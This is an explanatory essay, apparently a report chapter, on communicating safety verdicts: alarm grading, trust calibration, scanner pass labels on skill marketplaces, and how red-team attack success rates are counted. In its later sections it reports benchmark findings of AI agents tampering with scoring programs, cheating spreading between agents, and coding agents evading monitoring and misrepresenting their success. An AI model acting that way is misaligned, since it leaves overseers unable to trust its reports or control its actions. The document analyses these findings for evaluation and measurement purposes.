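Among people who could not open the picture, users of the graded system repaired the container after 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings. Users of the binary system repaired it after about two-thirds of their alerts and made more wrong decisions overall. When people could open the picture, grading no longer affected accuracy, but it changed what they checked. Binary users opened the picture for 92% of alerts. Graded users opened it for 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms, and they completed more orders in the time they saved. They also reported more trust in their system.

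*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage alarm, more with a three-stage alarm and the most with a binary alarm.

Earlier results were less encouraging. Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms in 1988, but their experiment had only four participants. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, the graded alarms in that experiment helped people respond to alerts only when the workload was high. Clark, Peyton and Bustamante found in 2009 that a graded alarm with a low threshold for its first warning did no better than a binary alarm prone to misses. Checking was also unusually easy in the chemical plant, because looking at the picture took little time and removed all doubt. Reading a skill's code takes much longer and may leave the question open. *Investigating benefits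 of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, therefore examined how the results depend on the effort of checking and on the mix of alerts.

In the chemical plant experiment, the graded system showed amber only for containers that the binary system showed as red, and both systems gave the green light to the same containers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond when designers divide the all-clears, as a developer does by rating one risk "very low" and another "low". The graded system also shifted the problem of ignored alarms to the amber warnings. People without the picture left the container alone after 69% of amber warnings, so a real fault behind an amber light was less likely to be repaired than one behind an undivided alarm. People could likewise ignore a "suspicious" label on a harmful skill if most skills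 with that label turn out to be harmless.

### Showing how confident a system is

An aid can also display its confidence in each recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display on 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

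The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A single figure for overall reliability gave pilots much less help in deciding when to follow the aid.

That benefit may not carry over to other tasks. A 2012 doctoral study compared several confidence displays with a control that showed no confidence information, and found no difference in trust or decision quality. Its author doubted whether people had used the confidence information at all, and recommended testing such displays against a control group before adopting them. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group had a reliability figure, so their experiment doesn't show how either group would have compared with pilots who knew nothing about the aid's accuracy.

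People can over-trust an AI system even when its confidence figures are accurate. The evidence comes from a recent experiment in which a system gave its confidence with every answer.

### Trust and reliance on AI advice

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to solve 30 problems in a row with a simulated AI assistant. Twenty doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions. For each problem, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and made a final choice. After each final choice, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

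In a study of doctors advised by an AI, the AI was right 71% of the time, and its confidence figures matched its accuracy. The doctors were right 74% of the time without it, so they had no general reason to defer. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with little trust in the AI rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when they had first chosen a different one, compared with 40% otherwise.

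Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between trust and wrongly rejecting good advice ranged from −0.74 to −0.90. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions at each trust level before calculating these figures, which averages out most of the differences between individuals. A correlation of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that one doctor's trust rating predicts that doctor's next decision nearly as well. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, so people with high trust may also have been less sure of their own answers.

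The follow-up experiments tested remedies and provide stronger evidence because they assigned participants to conditions at random. One remedy was to have the AI give one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. When participants saw these reasons only at moments of high trust (above 8 out of 10), over-reliance at those moments fell by 10 to 23% and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 8 to 20%. The benefit was smaller when the reasons appeared with every answer. Among laypeople using an overconfident version of the AI, those with high trust did worse when they always saw such reasons than when they never did. On the science questions, a ten-second pause before people could accept the advice also reduced over-reliance. Showing a message that the AI was "thinking" when trust was low did not help any group.

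A standard disclaimer may not prevent over-trust, because people may stop considering a caution that appears beside every result, much as they stop responding to frequent alarms. But a writer can't easily reserve cautions for readers who trust too much. After every problem, Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants how much they trusted the AI. They also tried to infer trust from participants' behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to replace asking.

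### Readers who see one verdict and never learn the outcome

Nearly all of these participants saw dozens of cases, and many found out at once when they were wrong. In the chemical plant, people first practised on 60 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, to learn how far to trust each colour. A company board, by contrast, may read one audit of one system. If that system then leaks customer data in small amounts, the board may never find out, or never connect the leak with a gap in the audit. Problems were also far more common in the laboratory than they usually are in practice. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, half of all trials contained a problem.

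The complacency experiments apply much better to people who see verdicts often, like a developer who installs skills every week or the bank employee approving transfers, than to a board reading its first audit. This kind of complacency builds up over a long series of successes, which the board hasn't seen. If the board trusts the audit too much, the trust must come from something else, such as the auditor's reputation or a wish to launch on time.

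People need feedback to correct how much they trust a system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) treats appropriate reliance as something that people have to readjust when a system's performance changes or conflicts with other information. The doctors could readjust after every diagnosis, and at high trust they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. The experiments don't settle whether a board will trust an audit too much or too little, because a board has weeks rather than seconds, can hire its own experts, and may start out sceptical. Experience is unlikely to correct either mistake, so the text of the verdict has to do much of what feedback did in the laboratory.

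The omission errors in Skitka and colleagues' experiment probably carry over better, because the explanation for them doesn't depend on long experience with the aid. People overlooked evidence in plain view when nothing directed them to it. A board with a full agenda also has many demands on its attention, although these experiments tested attention over a few seconds, not a whole meeting. If the audit didn't cover payments, stating this in the verdict would direct the board to the gap, which "pass" alone would not do.

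Only some of the advantages of graded alarms carry over to safety verdicts. Much of the benefit in the chemical plant came from sorting many alerts so that people could check the doubtful ones first. A marketplace user with 20 skills to review could do the same, but a board with one audit has nothing to sort. People in the plant had also learned from practice how reliable red and amber alerts were. A board that reads "low" has had no such practice, so it needs the writer to explain what the word means, and likewise any confidence figure. The pilots could see whether the aircraft was responding and change course, whereas a board may have to commit itself before it can see any results.

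Experiments on certification labels and AI documentation come closer to the situation of a board that reads one audit a year. In one respect, such a board may be easier to warn than laboratory participants. Constant counterarguments seem to lose their force through repetition, and the board rarely sees them. Repetition is more of a problem for a marketplace user, who sees the same sentence under every clean label.

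## Pass labels in security scanners

For most skills on the ClawHub marketplace, the scanners' verdict is the main sign users can see that anyone has checked the skill. Of the 65,175 skills that Xiong and Zhang found there in June 2026, 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85% of the skills with readable text showed signs of using a sensitive capability, most often running shell commands or connecting to the internet.

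### From three scanners to one word

ClawHub compresses the evidence twice. First, each scanner reduces its findings to a status. Then ClawScan, the marketplace's language-model review, reduces the three results and its other information about the skill to one word.

VirusTotal's status doesn't show how many antivirus engines flagged the skill, and SkillSpector's doesn't show its score or the issues behind it. The final verdict also doesn't show whether the scanners' results conflicted or the model's level of confidence. ClawScan recorded high confidence for 87% of skills, medium for 12.5% and low for 0.4%, but the "clean" label is the same at every confidence level.

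Koc and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. For each verdict, the table shows the share of skills that each scanner had flagged. Some skills count in more than one column because several scanners flagged them.

| Final verdict | Number of skills | VirusTotal | Static scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
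| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

At least one scanner objected to 37% of the skills labelled "clean". Most of those objections are SkillSpector advisories, which 32.7% of clean skills carry. Koc and colleagues see no contradiction in this, because an advisory describes what the user is accepting without implying wrongdoing by the skill's author. One clean skill copies the user's meeting notes to local files through a login session already open on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. The skill is open about what it does, so "clean" is a fair judgement of its honesty. But someone with confidential meetings would want to know about the login session, which the label doesn't mention.

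A "malicious" verdict can also mislead. One skill with that verdict is a browser tool openly promoted as a way to get around websites' bot checks. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it, but it doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it.

A skill's page can restore some of the lost detail. The page for ClawHub's *Skillscanner* (2026), a skill that looks up scan results for other skills, shows when Skillscanner itself was scanned. It also shows "Findings (0)" and "No suspicious patterns detected", followed by two concerns that a reader who stopped at the zero would miss. One is that users may trust the outside scanner's "SAFE" result too much.

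### Scans that failed or never ran

Some verdicts rest on incomplete evidence. In Koc and colleagues' data, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and 233 had an outdated one, but ClawScan still gave each a verdict. When the researchers compared scanners, they grouped missing, failed and outdated scans with clean ones as "non-positive". This is a cautious way to count flags because it includes only those a scanner raised. But if a skill's page used the same rule, readers couldn't tell whether a scan had found nothing or had never been completed or updated.

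Xiong and Zhang kept "indeterminate" as a separate status. They found that 3,185 listings, about 5% of the marketplace, lacked a usable result from at least one scanner, and they left those listings out of their comparison of the three scanners.

The five per cent of skills without VirusTotal results may not be spread evenly. Results arrive some time after a skill is submitted, so newly published skills are more likely to lack them. By the Bayes calculation, an unscanned skill is as likely to be bad as the average submission, so a clean label on it reassures the user without evidence.

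### Why disagreement does not measure error

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills in the data. These figures can't show whether the scanners are usually wrong.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the scanners flag skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, VirusTotal 8% and the static scanner 7%, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have been matched by another scanner. SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the flags that only one scanner raised. The overlap is much larger as a share of the other two scanners' flags. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged.

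Some of that overlap is due to chance, because a scanner that flags half of everything will match about half of any list. Koc and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The three pairs of scanners scored between 0.045 and 0.082.

Scanners can have low agreement, even after correcting for chance, without any of them being wrong, because they look for different things. If VirusTotal finds no known malware in a skill and SkillSpector finds that the skill requests more access than it needs, both results are correct. Disagreement between two scanners proves that one is wrong only when both check for the same thing, and even then it doesn't show which one.

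Agreement among the scanners doesn't prove they are right, either. None of the three fully observes a skill while it runs, so all three can miss the same problem. ClawScan's verdict can't be treated as the correct answer, because it comes from a language model. SkillSpector also relies partly on one, so the two may agree because they make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues therefore call their labels a "silver standard" and propose that people review a sample, with extra weight on the disputed cases.

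*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five. Across the two marketplaces' scanners, the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%. Whether a skill gets a pass label therefore depends heavily on which scanner its marketplace chose.

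### What human reviewers found

To measure a scanner's errors, someone has to decide which skills really are a problem. Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 ClawHub skills. Each first worked alone, without seeing the scanners' results, and then they discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if they found a definite concern that deserved human review, for example about privacy or money, which is a much broader test than whether the skill is malicious. After discussion, they had flagged 69 skills and cleared 111.

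The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276. Xiong and Zhang used only skills that exactly matched an archive frozen in March 2026, to ensure that reviewers and scanners had judged the same files. They also oversampled rare combinations of scanner results, then weighted the cases so the estimates describe the whole pool. In the next table, precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

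| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% (53–70) | 81% (76–87) | 67% (56–78) |
| Static scanner | 22% (17–27) | 95% (92–99) | 75% (57–92) |
| VirusTotal | 25% (19–31) | 85% (81–88) | 51% (39–63) |

When all three scanners had found nothing, reviewers still found a concern in 24% of skills after weighting, which is the most important figure for a pass label. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool deserved a flag, so a clean result from all three scanners did reduce the chance of a concern, but about one skill in four still had something that a person ought to look at.

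Passing all three scanners was also no better than passing the best one. By the same arithmetic, about 23% of the skills that the language-model scanner passed deserved a flag, compared with about 24% of those that passed all three. The other two scanners flagged roughly 25 more skills in the pool, but only four or five of those deserved it. With so few cases, the difference between 23% and 24% isn't meaningful. A label that lists three scanners may suggest much more assurance than the extra two provide.

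These estimates may not hold for the rest of ClawHub. The pool contains fewer than 1% of the skills that all three scanners covered, and none that had changed since March. The reviewers could also be wrong. VirusTotal might detect a malicious file that looks harmless to a person reading it, in which case some of its apparent false alarms were correct.

Holzbauer and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that scanners mostly raise false alarms. They took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and used a language model to compare each skill with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign.

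The two studies mostly differ in what they count as a problem. Holzbauer and colleagues count a flag on an honest but careless skill as a false alarm, while Xiong and Zhang's reviewers could count it as correct. Holzbauer and colleagues also examined only flagged skills, so they can't tell how many bad ones got through. If they are right that malicious skills are rare, users can worry less about theft, but a "clean" label is no more reliable as a sign that a skill is well made.

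### Do labels make people trust AI more?

The harm a wrong label does depends on how much people rely on it. The closest experiments are on certification labels for AI systems, which are meant to show that a system has passed an audit.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100. Each person rated one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They then learned about a real certification label and rated the same systems again with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by about 8 and 5 points respectively.

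The label in that study covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that it had no measure of accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". A person who trusts a diagnostic system more because of this label may be relying on the system's accuracy, which the audit never measured. Only 55% of the people surveyed thought the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet 81% preferred a system with it.

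The same people gave both sets of ratings, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in the first of its three experiments by comparing people who saw a label with people who didn't. Across the experiments, a simple label raised both trust and the intention to use AI. A label that also listed the principles behind it raised them further. Adding text to a label can therefore increase trust, even if the writer adds it to make readers more careful.

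People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. On a marketplace, an author whose skill has not yet been scanned could therefore lose users to one whose skill passed a weak scan.

Unlike some other experiments, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. If the same is true of scanners, a well-known security company's name on a label could increase trust more than the scan's accuracy does.

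Experience with a system may correct some of the misplaced trust in a pass label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI vendor's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification raised trust and lowered vigilance before people had used the system. After they had used it, the system's reliability mattered most. This may help users of products whose mistakes are easy to see, but users may never notice a skill that quietly copies files.

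Most of these results are ratings of trust, which don't show what people stop doing after they see a label. In medical screening, this problem is called false reassurance. Someone who tests negative might later ignore a symptom that would otherwise have sent them to a doctor, and because screening misses some cases, a few of those people will be ill. To look for false reassurance from skill labels, researchers would have to observe whether users of "clean" skills read the requested permissions less often or respond more slowly when something odd happens. Figures from medicine couldn't replace that research, because a patient may feel a symptom, while a user may have no sign that a skill is leaking data.

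### The case for a binary label

A user has to either install a skill or not, so somebody must turn the scan evidence into a yes or a no. If marketplaces responded to these problems by dropping the label and publishing the full scan results, each user would have to make that judgment, usually with less knowledge and less time than the marketplace has.

Many users wouldn't read the full results. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances, along with a research paper, a model card and other reports on the same model. The interviewees valued the labels for speeding up decisions and found the other formats slow to read. One said that with a familiar label, "you don't even have to read" the sources.

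That remark describes the risk as well as the benefit. The labels in the study were also more complicated than a pass. They had colours, several measurements and an overall grade, and people misread them. Some couldn't tell how the overall grade was calculated or what green meant. One thought "robustness" meant the model seldom made things up, when it referred to how well the model handled deliberately altered inputs. A binary label has fewer parts to misunderstand. Sixteen interviews, some with people who had worked with the researchers, can't show how common such mistakes are, but they are a reason not to assume that a more detailed label will be better understood.

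The main objection to a binary label is that it sets one threshold for everybody. A hobbyist with nothing valuable on a spare laptop can accept risks that a bank can't. The objection is strong if the label means that a skill is safe enough to install. It is much weaker if the label only gives the result of a scan, because the hobbyist and the bank can then make different decisions from the same result.

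### Rules for a pass label

The label should describe the scan's result with wording such as "No known problem found", which stays true even if the scan missed something. Calling a skill "safe" makes a claim about everything it might do on any user's computer, which no scanner has checked.

ClawHub couldn't simply replace "clean" with that phrase, because a third of its clean skills carry an advisory. For those, the label could name the kind of problem the scan ruled out and then give the advisory in plain words. The label for the skill that copies meeting notes might be "No known malware found. Uses your existing login to read your meeting notes." The second sentence is specific to the skill, so users are less likely to learn to skip it than a disclaimer on every page. The experiments on certification labels didn't test this wording, so we don't yet know whether it makes people more careful.

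A skill with a missing or failed scan needs a separate label, such as "not analysed". Xiong and Zhang recommend keeping such cases unresolved, sending them to a separate queue and showing why the result is unknown. If only some scans worked, the label can give the count, such as "two of three scans completed". Software that approves skills automatically should hold any skill labelled "not analysed". De Almeida and colleagues' results suggest that some users will avoid these skills. That may be unfair to an honest author, but it is a sensible response to an unchecked skill, and it gives the marketplace a reason to finish the scan.

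The label also needs the date of the scan and the version of the skill, because results can change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, from around March 2026, and 8% in Koc and colleagues' data, from the end of May. New skills, changes to the scanner and different ways of counting could each explain part of the drop. A VirusTotal pass from March may not mean the same thing as one from May, and without a date a user can't tell them apart.

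A label with all of this information might read: "No known malware found in version 1.4. Scanned 30 April 2026; two of three scans completed. Uses your existing login to read your meeting notes." This is much longer than "clean", but it still fits beside an install button.

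## Numeric scores in red-team reports

A red-team report usually gives a number where a scanner gives a label such as "clean", but one test can yield very different numbers depending on what is counted. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition in which nearly 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts across 22 models, or 3.4%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* put the failure rate at 100%. Both figures are correct, because 3.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded and 100% is the share of agents that failed at least once.

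### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate depends on choices that the percentage doesn't show. These include how many attempts each target gets, how skilled the attackers are and how long they have, who or what grades the replies, and whether the system's safeguards are on.

The number of attempts can affect a red-team score more than any other factor. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually measure the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, such as help with a fraudulent website. If testers count a goal as met when any one attempt succeeds, they can raise the score just by trying more often.

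Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The newer jailbreak scored 89% and the older one 31%. But for each goal, the comparison used 392 replies for the newer jailbreak and only one for the older. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore couldn't show which jailbreak was better.

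In one test without a jailbreak, researchers sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with the randomness of its replies increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one reply each. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study scored 88%, though with a different grader. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

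Attackers also differ a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety test results, reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models, and that only 1,179 of those people succeeded. A company that hired its testers from the other three-quarters could have received a score of zero.

Some requests aren't harmful, so a high success rate on them is hardly evidence of danger. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not.

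The grader can push the score in either direction. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected score is

sensitivity × *a* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *a*)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that the grader calls harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a grader that is right about 80% of the replies from each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures with 16% false alarms, and 90% of the second's with 30% false alarms. At the low end of the scale, false alarms can make up the whole score. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies gives a perfect system a score of 1%.

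### A low rate over many attempts

The rule of three starts from the chance that a run of independent attempts contains no success, which is (1 − *p*)ᵏ for *k* attempts with a success rate of *p*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

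| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

In Gray Swan's public challenge of November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the model that was hardest to break. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

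Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. The figure is too high when some requests are much more likely to work than others. An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a 0.1% chance of working, or that one request in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. As they increased the randomness of a model's replies, the success rate for single attempts mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate for 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of working instead of practically none.

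The formula gives too low a figure when attackers learn from each other's successes. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks also work on other models, so one attacker's success makes others more likely to succeed. The formula can also give too high a figure when defences respond to attacks, for instance if the provider closes an account after a few suspicious messages.

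The table is therefore a rough guide to how quickly small rates add up. If testers have made repeated attempts, they should report the success rates they measured after, say, 1, 10 and 100 tries, so that readers don't have to extrapolate.

### How 0.15 became 0.73

The number of attempts allowed also affects scores on tests of a model's capabilities. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

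The primary source, the 9 May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, gives the new score as 0.73. The test was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a person several hours. Google left out two tasks because they need internet access, and set the scale so that a good human-written solution scores 1. In a short note, Google says it corrected the results "using METR's methodology", referring to the organisation that created the test. Stein-Perlman, rather than Google, attributes the change to the number of attempts.

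Google didn't rewrite the surrounding text to match, so the corrected card still says that the model averages roughly 10–30% of expert performance and is "still far from matching human performance". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report, describes the result in a third way, saying that the best solutions reached 50–125% of the score of the best expert-written ones. The verdict remained "CCL not reached" throughout, where a CCL, or critical capability level, is a level of ability at which Google thinks a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards.

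That verdict may well have been right. One of the two levels for AI research requires a model to automate the whole process at a competitive cost, and RE-Bench covers only some of the necessary skills. The other level concerns a substantial speed-up of AI progress, and there Google's argument relied on the model's "poor median performance". The median describes a typical attempt, but a company that can run ten attempts and keep the best one gets closer to the higher score, provided it can easily tell which attempt is best. On RE-Bench a program can score the solutions, but in open-ended research an expert might have to read all ten. Both scores are useful if the reader knows which one describes a typical attempt.

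Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if its model succeeded at least once in ten tries. According to Stein-Perlman, the company reasoned that developers could probably improve a model that passes 10% of the time to pass much more often. Stein-Perlman complains more broadly that companies seldom explain what result would change their minds. Without a stated threshold, a reader who sees a score rise almost fivefold can't judge how close it came to changing the verdict.

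### What a ranking can tell a buyer

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch. These are seven of the 20 models.

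| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, and chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these, but it doesn't reliably order models that are close together in the list. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place just above Gemini 4 Neon might change if the tests were repeated.

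The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first agent is useless to a buyer whose work resembles the one bad scenario. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, and a buyer should look at those before the overall score.

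A score may also change if the buyer uses the system differently from the testers. Instructions alone can make a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more after being told not to.

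An agent's score can change even more when it works in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A bank that runs hundreds of agents together can't assume that a low score from testing them one at a time will still apply.

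A model that scores well on cheating may not score well on other tests. Google's newest Gemini models rank behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's on this benchmark but, according to Faisal, are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Resistance to these attacks may matter more for an agent that handles customers' emails.

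Graders also miss some cheating. NIST says its cheating figures count only what its current tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model", and AISI treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. Developers may also have trained their models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests of this kind. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is hard to rule out for the alignment benchmarks companies report. Gray Swan reduces the problem by keeping its test items private. It also pays for its public tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

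The bank could sensibly use the ranking to make a shortlist, then test two or three models on its own tasks and keep checking them in use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows how such checks can be done. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because they cover different behaviour, but they come from actual work, which is what a buyer wants to know about.

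The news report on the tracker also shows how easily a percentage's denominator can become unclear. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in "0.8% of scenarios", which is impossible with 25 scenarios, since even one is 4%. Faisal also writes that attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be 14.1 attempts. If the figure is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, the formula gives a single-attempt rate of about 17%, and readers who compared 94.3% with another model's single-attempt rate would greatly overestimate the Nvidia model's relative vulnerability.

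### Precise figures and stated ranges

The form of a number affects what people conclude from it. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave students problems such as working out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when the problems used natural frequencies, which are plain counts such as "10 of every 1,000 women".

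Those problems required people to combine a base rate with a test's error rates, so the finding applies most directly to verdicts on single items, like a scanner's "clean" label. For these, a writer can start from 1,000 skills and count how many bad ones get through. A simple attack success rate doesn't require combining rates, but "about 3 in every 1,000 attempts" is still better than "0.3%" in one respect, because the writer has to name what is being counted.

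People tend to react to the number of bad events and overlook the total number of cases, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein's *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), people could win a prize by drawing a red bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, even though their chances were worse. Kimihiko Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous Than 24.14%* (1997) found that people rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100. A headline about "62,000 successful attacks" probably has the same effect. Writers who compare systems should use the same denominator for all of them, and a small one if possible.

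A precise figure probably invites some over-trust. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez et al., 2014) found that people take precision as a sign of the speaker's confidence. *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports* (Samadi, 2026) argues that a tidy table can make a safety claim look more settled than the test behind it justifies. Samadi bases this on company reports and did not test readers, but the argument fits the Gray Swan example. "4.1%" suggests that the first decimal place is meaningful, but the interval of 1.2% to 7.8% shows that even the whole number is uncertain, so "about 4%" would be more honest.

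Red-team reports should print an uncertainty interval with each score, and the evidence suggests that this won't lead readers to dismiss the result. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with over 5,000 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Vague statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

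If a range barely reduces trust, writers can include one without losing much credibility, but it may also do little to correct a reader who trusts the figure too much. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment and migration and mostly measured trust, so they don't show whether a bank would test an agent further after seeing a wide interval.

An interval also accounts only for sampling error. In the example of the grader that turned a true rate of 50% into a score of 60%, running 10,000 attempts would give an interval of about 59% to 61%, so more testing would make the wrong score look more certain. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) puts it, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Intervals are still worth printing because they stop people from reading too much into small samples and small differences, but the writer has to describe the test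 to inform readers about other sources of error.

### Results with and without safeguards

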